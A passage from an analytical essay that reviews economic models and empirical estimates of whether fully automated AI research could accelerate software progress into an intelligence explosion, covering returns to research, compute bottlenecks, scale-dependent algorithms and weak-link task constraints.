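Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how soon full automation could make AI progress ten times faster. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is 1.39. λ exceeds β by 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double through software alone.

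The pace is ten times faster once efficiency has doubled about 8.5 times, a gain of nearly 370-fold. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and add up the time they take:

$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^{9}}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

With these exponents, efficiency becomes infinite only two months later, so Jones's equation must fail soon after the date it predicts, if not before.

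A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. Models normally limit λ to 1, as Tadepalli's does. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and explain that their data are too limited to determine each exponent separately. When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, the data determine only the ratio of the exponents, so 0.5 and 0.36 fit as well as 1.40 and 1.01. Ho and Whitfill hope the ratio is still reasonably accurate.

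If the ratio r is right but λ is 1, then β is 0.72 and progress takes 23 months to become ten times faster, or 44 months if λ is 0.5. But if β is 1.01 and only λ is too high, lowering λ to 1 reduces r to 0.99, and progress does not accelerate. The data are not enough to tell which correction is right.

The same method gives the time to a tenfold pace for other values of r, again with a first doubling of 4.5 months:

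| r | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 15.1 years | 7.6 years | 5.5 years |
| 1.2 | 6.0 years | 3.1 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.39 | 3.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1.9 | 2.2 years | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |

With λ = 1, replacing Tadepalli's central estimate with Ho and Whitfill's for language models cuts the wait from more than seven years to little more than one. The lower estimate, r = 1.07, also requires far more room for improvement, because efficiency has to double about 50 times before the pace is ten times faster. That is a gain of roughly 10^15 on the same chips, and software would almost certainly reach a limit long before then. So an r just above 1 makes acceleration possible but hardly supports an intelligence explosion.

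All the times in the table are proportional to the length of the first doubling. A doubling every 4.5 months is a 6.3-fold gain per year, but Ho and Whitfill put recent gains in language models at about 3-fold. At that rate, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the 17 months become 29. But if efficiency did grow 6.3-fold a year while staff grew only 2.3-fold, r would be above 2 and progress would accelerate more sharply. Chan and colleagues also start from today's pace and leave out the jump in research effort that full automation could bring. If that jump is large, progress would be faster than they calculate.

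Even with accurate exponents, Jones's equation might give the wrong answer at such speeds. Economists have tested it mostly where research effort and technology grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply both many times over. The equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it would allow enough AI researchers to make any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill describe a more realistic alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of software limits the contribution of additional researchers, but this model is harder to fit to data.

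### Errors that make r look too low or too high

Most estimates cover only pretraining and leave out gains from fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. According to Forethought, a single such innovation often improves results in a particular area as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. Counting these gains would raise the growth of efficiency, and therefore r. Forethought guesses that these gains, together with methods for making models think faster, could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities could plausibly double it again. This is largely why its range for r reaches 4 when its estimate for computer vision is 1.4. A complete estimate would also have to count the people who do this work. If their number grew faster than that of other researchers, r would rise by less.

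Using training efficiency in place of inference efficiency probably also makes estimates of r too low, though the evidence for this is weaker. Chan and colleagues cite research that found the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Cheaper chips account for part of the fall, but software for running models may have improved faster than software for training them. In that case, the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run would grow faster than the usual estimates imply.

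Estimates of r based on counts of authors or staff can be too high or too low. Language models use residual connections, a technique inspired by work in computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses some of the research that improved them. The effect on r depends on how fast the missing research grew. Ho and Whitfill think that academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, including it would lower the growth of total effort and raise the estimate of r. For example, if efficiency grew 3-fold a year and total effort grew 1.7-fold instead of 2.3-fold, r would be 2.1 instead of 1.3. But work from outside the companies may contribute less, because nobody knows whether it will succeed in very large training runs until a company tries it.

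Staff counts also leave out the research that AI already does. If AI tools let each employee do more, research effort has grown faster than the number of employees, and r is lower than it appears. This error was probably small in 2023, but it will be much larger in estimates that use data from 2026.

Growth in physical compute is the most serious source of error. Companies added chips even faster than staff, and if those chips let researchers run more and larger experiments, some of the efficiency gains depended on hardware. Dividing the gains by staff growth then attributes them entirely to researchers, which makes r look too high for the case that matters here, when the stock of chips is fixed.

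Ho and Whitfill's second method shows how much leaving out compute could inflate r. They use figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, when staff grew 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute grew 3.7-fold, and they again assume that efficiency grew 3-fold a year. With staff as the only input, r is about 1.3. But OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, and after some adjustments Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two-thirds. With that weighting, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, and r falls to about 0.96.

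Even this return assumes that staff and compute increase together. If only the number of researchers can grow, the return is lower still. Ho and Whitfill calculate that in a simple case all their estimates would fall by a factor of three, to below 1. Forethought makes a smaller correction for fixed hardware, lowering its range from 1–4 to about 0.5–2.

Another reason to expect lower returns on fixed hardware is that some algorithms save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Each increase in scale therefore gave researchers new improvements to look for, and they probably found the easiest ones first. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have to keep searching at a scale where others had already looked.

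For these reasons, historical estimates slightly above 1 are weak evidence that software could keep accelerating on its own. The estimates around 1.9 are stronger evidence, but a threefold reduction would put even those below 1. The right correction depends on how well extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, get opposite answers depending on whether they assume that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs.

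## Whether experiments run short of compute

To find out whether a new model design or data mix works, researchers usually have to train models with it, often at several sizes, and compare the results with those of the old method. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments.

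If AI took over the research, a company could suddenly have millions of researchers but no more chips than before. The researchers might produce ideas much faster than the company could test them. The condition that r must exceed 1 assumes that research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency. If a shortage of compute for experiments limits that growth, better software still adds researchers, but each one achieves less, and progress can slow even when r is well above 1.

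### What a hundredfold rise in AI labour buys

With equal weights and fixed compute, the constant-elasticity function turns 100 times the labour into about 2, 10 or 30 times the research effort, for σ of 0.5, 1 and 2. Progress keeps accelerating after this jump only if still more labour also helps enough. If 1% more labour raises effort by e%, the growth rate of efficiency rises only when r × e is above 1:

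| σ | Effect of a further 1% of labour after the hundredfold rise | r needed for progress to accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | about 100 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 2 |
| 2 | 0.91% | 1.1 |

Here r is the return when labour and compute grow together.

Whitfill and Wu work out what happens as labour grows without limit. With σ above 1, compute eventually stops mattering, and an explosion only requires r to exceed 1. At σ = 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1, so r has to exceed 3 if labour's weight is one-third, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI. With σ below 1, growth can accelerate without limit only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software advances. They consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then also cause an explosion.

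Even if σ is below 1, progress can jump to a much faster pace, or accelerate temporarily, before the ceiling on effort limits it.

### Two estimates from the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies divided their research budgets between people and computing. They assume that each company buys the cheapest combination that achieves the research effort it wants. A company doing this spends until the last dollar on staff adds as much as the last dollar on compute, which leads to:

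$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of a FLOP. If people become more expensive relative to compute, companies should use more compute per employee, and σ measures how strongly they do so.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. The regressions use 27 company-years, although these ranges add up to 25. The regressions give each company its own constant, so lasting differences between companies do not affect the estimate.

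| Quantity | How they measured it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Headcounts from the business database PitchBook | Includes staff who do no research |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates, added up for each company and year | Repeats the previous year's figure when a company released no major model |
| Research compute | One-third of training compute | Applies one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 to every company and year |
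| Wages | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), otherwise job advertisements, salary websites and news | Much of it is guesswork |
| Price of compute | Rental prices of the chips each company probably used, per FLOP | The exact mix of chips is unknown |

This first version gives a σ of 2.58, which means that companies use about 28% more compute per employee if wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. On this estimate, AI labour could largely replace missing compute.

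The second version counts experiments instead of FLOP. It assumes that a useful experiment has to grow along with the largest training runs:

$$E = x\,\frac{K}{T}$$

T is training compute, and x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test with a thousandth of the compute is informative enough, x is 1,000. Replacing K with E in the production function adds the term (1 − σ) ln T to the equation and changes the estimate of σ to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

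Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with other samples and methods (standard errors in brackets):

| Sample or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024, when AI may already have helped with research | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
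| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to isolate outside changes in pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the first column is less robust than that suggests. Changing how they calculate compute prices moves σ to the other side of 1, and the estimate from 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out a value below 1. The first column still differs greatly from the second, because even σ = 0.89 would let unlimited labour raise effort more than 300-fold at equal weights.

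### Why one assumption reverses the answer

The same budget can support both conclusions. Suppose, for example, that wages stay the same and the price of compute halves. A company keeps its staff but doubles its spending on research compute, so it has four times as much compute per employee. Since the price of labour relative to compute has only doubled, this implies a σ of 2.

Now suppose the largest training runs have also grown fourfold, and useful experiments have to grow with them. The company can run the same number of experiments as before, but each one costs twice as much because it needs four times the compute at half the price per unit. The company has paid the higher price without replacing any experiments with people, which implies a σ of zero.

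Similarly, compute at the four companies became much cheaper relative to wages, but the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. The companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. This could mean either that they were replacing labour with cheaper compute, or that experiments were becoming more expensive and they could not manage with fewer of them.

Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both versions. The first has better data, but if its equation were right, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate of σ. This is a fair reason to doubt the first version but much weaker support for the second, because they set research compute to one-third of training compute in every year. As they acknowledge, the number of frontier experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second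 version's equation, so its very close fit is partly automatic.

The ratio of one-third also looks doubtful. If OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024, it used nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs. The two figures may measure different things. An error that was the same every year would not affect σ, because each company's constant would absorb it, but a ratio that changed over the years could badly distort the second estimate.

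Both versions have other problems. Wages and compute use may influence each other, both versions treat all labour as equally skilled, and the few companies studied were all growing quickly, so they provide little independent evidence. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Experiments might have to grow with training runs to stay useful, because some algorithms show their full value only in large training runs. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues trained two kinds of small language model, LSTMs and transformers, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

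Removing most of the refinements that researchers had made to transformers since 2017 gave a different result. The older transformer was less efficient, but by about the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated the gains since 2012 to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical large budget in 2023:

| Change | Reduction in compute needed |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
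| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

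An earlier analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found almost no sign of such scale dependence. It fitted several equations to data on published models, and those that let the benefit of scale change over time did little better than equations with no algorithmic progress. Newer models in that data also tended to be larger, which makes the effects of algorithmic progress and scale hard to separate, so the direct comparison of LSTMs and transformers is stronger evidence. But that comparison extrapolates from very small models, and researchers have spent much less effort on finding the best way to scale LSTMs than transformers.

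Scale dependence has two consequences for a company with a fixed stock of chips. First, ideas it already uses stop becoming more valuable. If developers kept the same modern transformer design and only made their training runs larger, efficiency would appear to rise by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Part of the algorithmic progress in past data therefore comes from larger runs and would end when runs stopped growing.

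The share of progress lost could be smaller than 88%. By the same extrapolation, transformers had a 77-fold advantage at the compute budgets of 2017, and a company could have had that advantage without training anything larger. A leading company today would also be limited to a scale that is already very large, where such ideas help most. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that if progress depends on scale, better algorithms may raise capability more at large fixed budgets than at small ones.

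Second, good new ideas become harder to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a new algorithm might look unremarkable in small tests, or even do worse than the old one, and still be much better in a large run. A company that could run only small tests might discard it. This could be more serious than the first problem, because millions of AI researchers would be producing ideas that nobody could reliably judge.

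### Learning from smaller experiments

Researchers may be able to avoid this problem by measuring how an algorithm's advantage changes with scale. In the LSTM comparison, for example, all the models were tiny, but the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within that range, so the trend was visible without a large run. The 352-fold figure depends on extrapolating across several orders of magnitude, so anyone who accepts it already accepts that kind of extrapolation.

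Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute shortages as mixed. They cite two scaling studies as evidence that extrapolation from very small runs is possible, but the history of those studies also shows how it can fail. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used small runs to estimate how to divide training compute between a larger model and more data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should use much more data than Kaplan's results suggested. Following the earlier advice would have wasted almost three-quarters of the compute at 2023 budgets, according to the 3.7-fold estimate above.

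Later work traced the error partly to the small size of the runs, but also to leaving some parameters out of the count and using an unsuitable setting at the start of training. More careful researchers could have avoided some of these mistakes without more compute. This supports the hope that abundant AI labour would improve extrapolation. If it did, x would rise over time in Whitfill and Wu's second version, whereas their conditions for an explosion assume x stays constant.

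Davidson presents the broadest case against the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The objection often relies on studies of other industries. One study found an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Applied to AI, that value would limit progress to roughly six times its present pace. Estimates across the economy imply limits between about 2 and 100 times the present pace.

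Davidson doubts that such numbers apply to AI research. Most studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, but automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. A survey this small is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but it does suggest that researcher quality matters, which a count of workers leaves out.

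Over longer periods, companies can also reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. AI researchers could design more informative experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make their code run faster. They might also build better software around existing models or use those models to generate training data. Compute would block progress only if it held back all of these methods. Chan and colleagues add that some algorithmic progress may need no experiments at all. The argument is persuasive for the first improvements, but some of these methods can save only so much. Stopping a bad experiment early, for example, saves at most the compute that experiment would have used.

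For these reasons, Davidson finds a limit below ten times today's pace implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. The choice within this range matters little at first and a great deal later:

| Increase in labour | Effort at σ = 0.83 | Effort at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 6 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000-fold | 20 | 316 |

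Forethought concludes that compute is unlikely to stop an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. The claim about the early stages is justified for the initial jump in pace, but not for acceleration after it. At σ = 0.83, once labour has grown 100-fold, a further 1% increase in labour adds only 0.28% to research effort. Unless experiments also needed less compute, progress would then keep accelerating only if r were above 3.5.

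### When better software makes experiments cheaper

Davidson's most important reply is that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can use the same compute to run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments that train models of the same capability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the threshold for r returns to 1. This assumes that efficiency improves equally for training the models in experiments and for running the AI researchers, which need not be true.

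The reply fails if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training run. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 experiments, each using 1% as much as its largest run. Better algorithms then double the effective compute of all its chips. The largest run doubles in effective compute, so an experiment at 1% of that size needs twice as much too, and the company can still run only 100. The efficiency gain cancels out, which is why Whitfill and Wu do not treat it as a way around the limit.

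Forethought answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence against a σ of exactly zero. It is weaker evidence against a value such as 0.5, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and the leading companies may have taken a larger share of the world's compute.

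A company could also stop enlarging its main model for a while and use every gain in efficiency to run more experiments at the old scale. Its experiments would then no longer have to grow with frontier models, but any improvements that work only at small scale would be of little use once the company resumed larger runs.

Davidson defines an intelligence explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. He gives a 10–40% chance that one happens despite limits on compute. A range this wide seems appropriate, since nobody has measured how large a useful experiment must be.

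### How to tell which version is right

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare the teams' progress. Since this would be expensive, they propose using AI labour in place of some human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill also recommend randomising compute budgets, and studying how results change with scale.

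The size of the change in labour would matter a great deal. With equal weights and λ = 1, the constant-elasticity function predicts these increases in progress on fixed compute:

| Increase in labour | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | none | 1.33-fold | 1.41-fold | 1.46-fold |
| 10-fold | none | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |

Managers' guesses about the effect of doubling the number of researchers might show whether σ is near zero, but they would hardly help distinguish 0.5 from 2. An experiment with at least ten times the labour could distinguish those values, and AI systems make an experiment that large much more practical. Its results would apply to human-level AI researchers only if current systems were good enough at research.

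Even a precise value of σ would not show whether experiments must grow with training runs. A company could test this directly with ideas it had already tried in large runs, by asking researchers who did not know the results to choose the best ones from small experiments. It would repeat this for final runs of different sizes and record the smallest experiments that led to reliable choices. The version with σ = 2.58 would be closer to the truth if these experiments stayed the same size in FLOP, and the version with σ near zero would be closer if they grew in proportion to the final run.

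The answer may well lie in between. Suppose the size an experiment needs to be useful grows with the square root of the size of the largest training run. A 100-fold gain in efficiency would then make the largest run 100 times as large in effective compute and each useful experiment ten times as large, so the company could run ten times as many experiments. If labour could not replace experiments at all, research effort would grow with the square root of efficiency, and r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Both central estimates of r for language models, 1.07 and 1.89, are below 2.

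## Whether tasks AI cannot do hold research back

Like experiments, tasks that AI cannot do could limit a company with millions of AI researchers, because people would have to do those tasks. For example, AI might be able to write code and run experiments but not tell which experiments are worthwhile. A thousandfold increase in AI labour would then leave the same few people making those choices, and progress would depend on how fast they could decide.

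### Growth when every task is necessary

Most models of this problem build on Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treat production as a range of tasks, all of them necessary. Machines do a share α of the tasks and people do the rest. If K machines and L people spread evenly over their tasks, output is:

$$Y = \left[\alpha\left(\frac{K}{\alpha}\right)^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

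Here σ is below 1, so the tasks are complements. Raising α concentrates people on fewer tasks, which gives each remaining human task more labour, but it also spreads the machines over more tasks, which gives each automated task less machine input. Automation therefore raises output only if machines supply more input per task than people do.

The model helps explain why two centuries of automation have not led to explosive growth. If machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year and σ = 0.5, the effect is the same as making people about 4% more productive each year. In the long run, the economy grows by about 4% a year without accelerating. Even when machines do almost everything, the remaining human tasks still limit growth. Aghion and colleagues connect this to the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming,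 tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Spending shifts to whatever is essential and hard to improve. Aghion and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

### The weak-links argument

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the necessary tasks "weak links" and estimate how much they slow growth. (This is the Charles Jones behind the equation for research output.) If tasks that account for a share s of all costs suddenly became free and unlimited, output would rise by a factor of:

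$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. At σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would raise total output by only 2%. Cognitive work makes up roughly a third, and making all of it free would raise output by half. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, that second gain falls to less than a fifth. Output would rise further if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, which these figures leave out.

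To estimate how quickly weak links disappear, Jones and Tonetti study American industries since 1950. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the private sector would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. But Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to tell them which tasks were automated in which year, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT's answers imply, the estimated gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement in the private sector falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

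They then simulate a future in which automation also speeds up the discovery of new ideas, in one version at the pace of the whole private sector and in another at the pace of the computer industry. Their March 2026 draft marks the numbers as preliminary:

| | Pace of the private sector | Pace of the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining human tasks automated per year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
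| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | almost 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | infinite shortly before 2060 |

Growth accelerates in both versions, but slowly. The second version reaches infinity only if machines can eventually do every task, or all but a vanishing share. If people always had to do 3% of tasks, growth would speed up for a while and then fall to the rate at which people improve, which the model sets at 0.5% a year. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the vast majority of weak links must disappear before growth accelerates much.

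This is a strong reason not to expect an explosion as soon as AI becomes very good at a few things, but a much weaker reason to think that no explosion will come. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that automating the last tasks also removes the last bottlenecks. If full automation is possible, growth stays slow only when AI takes a long time to get from the easiest tasks to the hardest. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

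The dispute is therefore largely about how fast automation will proceed. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to Jones, predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to come earlier. Jones and Tonetti's simulations cannot show how fast AI will take over AI research, because their model has no separate AI research sector and automates research at the same pace as the production of ordinary goods.

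### Two conditions for acceleration

Tadepalli applies the task model to AI research itself and asks how fast automation has to be. A company has a fixed number of researchers, L, and a fixed amount of compute, Z, on which it runs AI. As before, A is the level of AI technology. When it rises, two things improve:

- Capability is the share α of research tasks that AI can do at all. The share that only people can do shrinks according to 1 − α = A^(−μ), so a 1% rise in A cuts it by μ%.
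- Efficiency is the amount of work that a unit of compute does on tasks AI can already do. It rises in proportion to A^η. Multiplying it by Z gives the company's AI labour, X, counted in human researchers.

"Efficiency" and "capability" have unusual meanings here. If AI could already write code, writing better code counts as efficiency. Capability increases only when AI can do a task it couldn't do before.

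If the company divides people and compute among tasks as well as it can, total research effort R is:

$$R = \left[\alpha^{1/\sigma}X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

This holds while there is enough AI labour for the tasks it can do. Once α exceeds X/(L + X), people return to some of the automated tasks, and effort is L + X.

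With σ at Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the formula gives these levels of research effort, as multiples of what the people would achieve alone:

| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 AI workers per person | 1,000 per person | 100,000 per person | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 354 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 | 39,500 | 134,000 |

In the first row, a 10,000-fold increase in AI labour raises research effort by less than 40%, because people still have to do half the tasks. This is how efficiency fails on its own. However cheap AI labour becomes, effort cannot exceed a human ceiling:

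$$R \le L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)} = L\,A^{\mu/(1-\sigma)}$$

In the first column of results, going from 90% to 99% of tasks achieves almost nothing. Ten AI workers and one person can do the work of eleven people at most, however many of the tasks AI can do. Extra capability spreads the same compute over more tasks without adding AI labour, so capability fails on its own too:

$$R \le L + X = L + cZA^{\eta}$$

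where c is a constant. The proof that acceleration requires both kinds of improvement follows from putting each limit into the growth rate of technology, δR^λ/A^β. With the human ceiling, the growth rate is at most a constant times A^(λμ/(1−σ) − β). This can keep rising only if λμ/(1 − σ) is greater than β. With the limit on total labour, it can keep rising only if λη is greater than β. Dividing by β turns these requirements into two returns, both of which have to exceed 1:

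$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}, \qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}$$

The efficiency returns, r_E, are the familiar returns to research, r, measured in AI labour, while the capability returns, r_C, are measured in doublings of the human ceiling.

Meeting both conditions is also enough for technology to reach infinity in finite time. As A grows, research effort eventually rises in proportion to whichever limit rises more slowly. If that limit rises fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, progress keeps accelerating. If either condition fails, growth cannot accelerate indefinitely, however large the other kind of improvement is.

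In Tadepalli's model, people always do some research tasks, but progress can still accelerate if their share of the tasks shrinks fast enough. Forethought instead starts from full automation, which removes the limit set by human work and leaves only the efficiency condition.

### From task lengths to a share of research

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

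Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The share of research that AI can do is then the share of working hours that people spend on tasks shorter than the horizon, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task.

The last assumption is that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution. Beyond some length, each doubling of task length cuts the share of work in longer tasks by the same factor. The human-only share is then proportional to h^(−k), where h is the horizon and k is the tail index, which measures how quickly long tasks become rare.

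Tadepalli estimates that k is 1.31, using the tasks longer than four hours among 96 METR tasks that people have completed under timed conditions. At that value, each doubling of the horizon leaves 2^(−1.31), or about 40%, of the human-only work. Tasks longer than four hours make up 74% of the total hours across the 96 tasks. If AI research had the same distribution, AI could do 26% of the work with a four-hour horizon, 70% with eight hours, 88% with 16 hours and 95% with 32 hours.

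Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, partly because training runs grew larger. Tadepalli estimates that better software caused 46% of the growth, and only that part would continue with a fixed stock of chips.

### The calibration

The efficiency returns are the 1.07 that Tadepalli gets by comparing the growth of efficiency with that of staff. The capability returns also come from growth rates, all measured logarithmically:

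$$r_C = \frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times 1.93}{(1-0.61)\times 0.86} \approx 3.45$$

The 1.93 is the growth rate of the horizon and the 0.86 is the growth rate of company staff, about 2.4-fold a year. Put as yearly changes, the two conditions look like this:

| | Change needed per year | Estimated change per year | Returns | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 2.4-fold rise | 2.5-fold rise | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
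| Capability | human-only share falls 28% | human-only share falls 69% | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |

The capability estimate also shows why Tadepalli's results differ so much from Jones and Tonetti's. In Tadepalli's calibration, software alone lets AI automate 69% of the remaining human tasks in a year, while in Jones and Tonetti's simulations the figure starts at 1.7% or 4%. Jones and Tonetti's lower σ matters much less, since putting σ = 0.3 into Tadepalli's formula reduces the capability returns to 1.9, which still meets the condition.

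Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that drew each input at random from a plausible range. The capability and efficiency conditions both held in 49% of them. The capability condition alone held in 37%, the efficiency condition alone in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

Tadepalli chose the ranges to span the published estimates, not to express how likely each value is, so the 49% is not the probability that progress will accelerate. The data are noisy and cover a period when compute and staff were both growing, and he thinks they could not support a precise probability even if the model were exactly right.

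The simulations are more useful for showing which measurement would help most. Learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether both conditions hold, while learning the other five inputs together would remove only 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how efficiency progress combines with those inputs. Both conditions held in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress, but in none of those in the slowest fifth.

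This ranking partly depends on how far apart Tadepalli placed the extreme values. For efficiency, they may still be too close together. The four estimates behind his baseline range from a 3.2-fold gain a year to a gain of only 9%. The lowest counts only the improvements to language models that help equally at every scale. The simulations mostly use gains between 1.5-fold and 7.5-fold, so they almost never include a value near 9%. Yet the 9% estimate could be the most relevant of the four if training runs stopped growing and the improvements that depend on scale ran out. Using it alone would give efficiency returns of about 0.1, while leaving it out of the average would raise them from 1.07 to about 1.26.

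### How well the assumptions hold up

The tail index, k, is estimated from very little data. Only 15 of METR's timed tasks take longer than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5. The estimate also depends on the cutoff, and including all tasks longer than one hour lowers it from 1.31 to 0.52. In a study of experienced programmers working on real issues, k is 1.87 above four hours. But METR had asked for issues that would take no more than two hours, which made long ones artificially rare.

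Tadepalli also looks at GDPval, a collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations whose longest task takes 605 hours. He reports an index of 1.34 with every task weighted equally. The model instead weights tasks by their hours, which for a Pareto distribution lowers the index by exactly one, to 0.34. The capability condition would then narrowly fail. This does not refute the baseline, because most of these tasks have little to do with AI research and the estimate depends heavily on the single longest one. But it shows that a collection with much longer tasks can give a very different answer.

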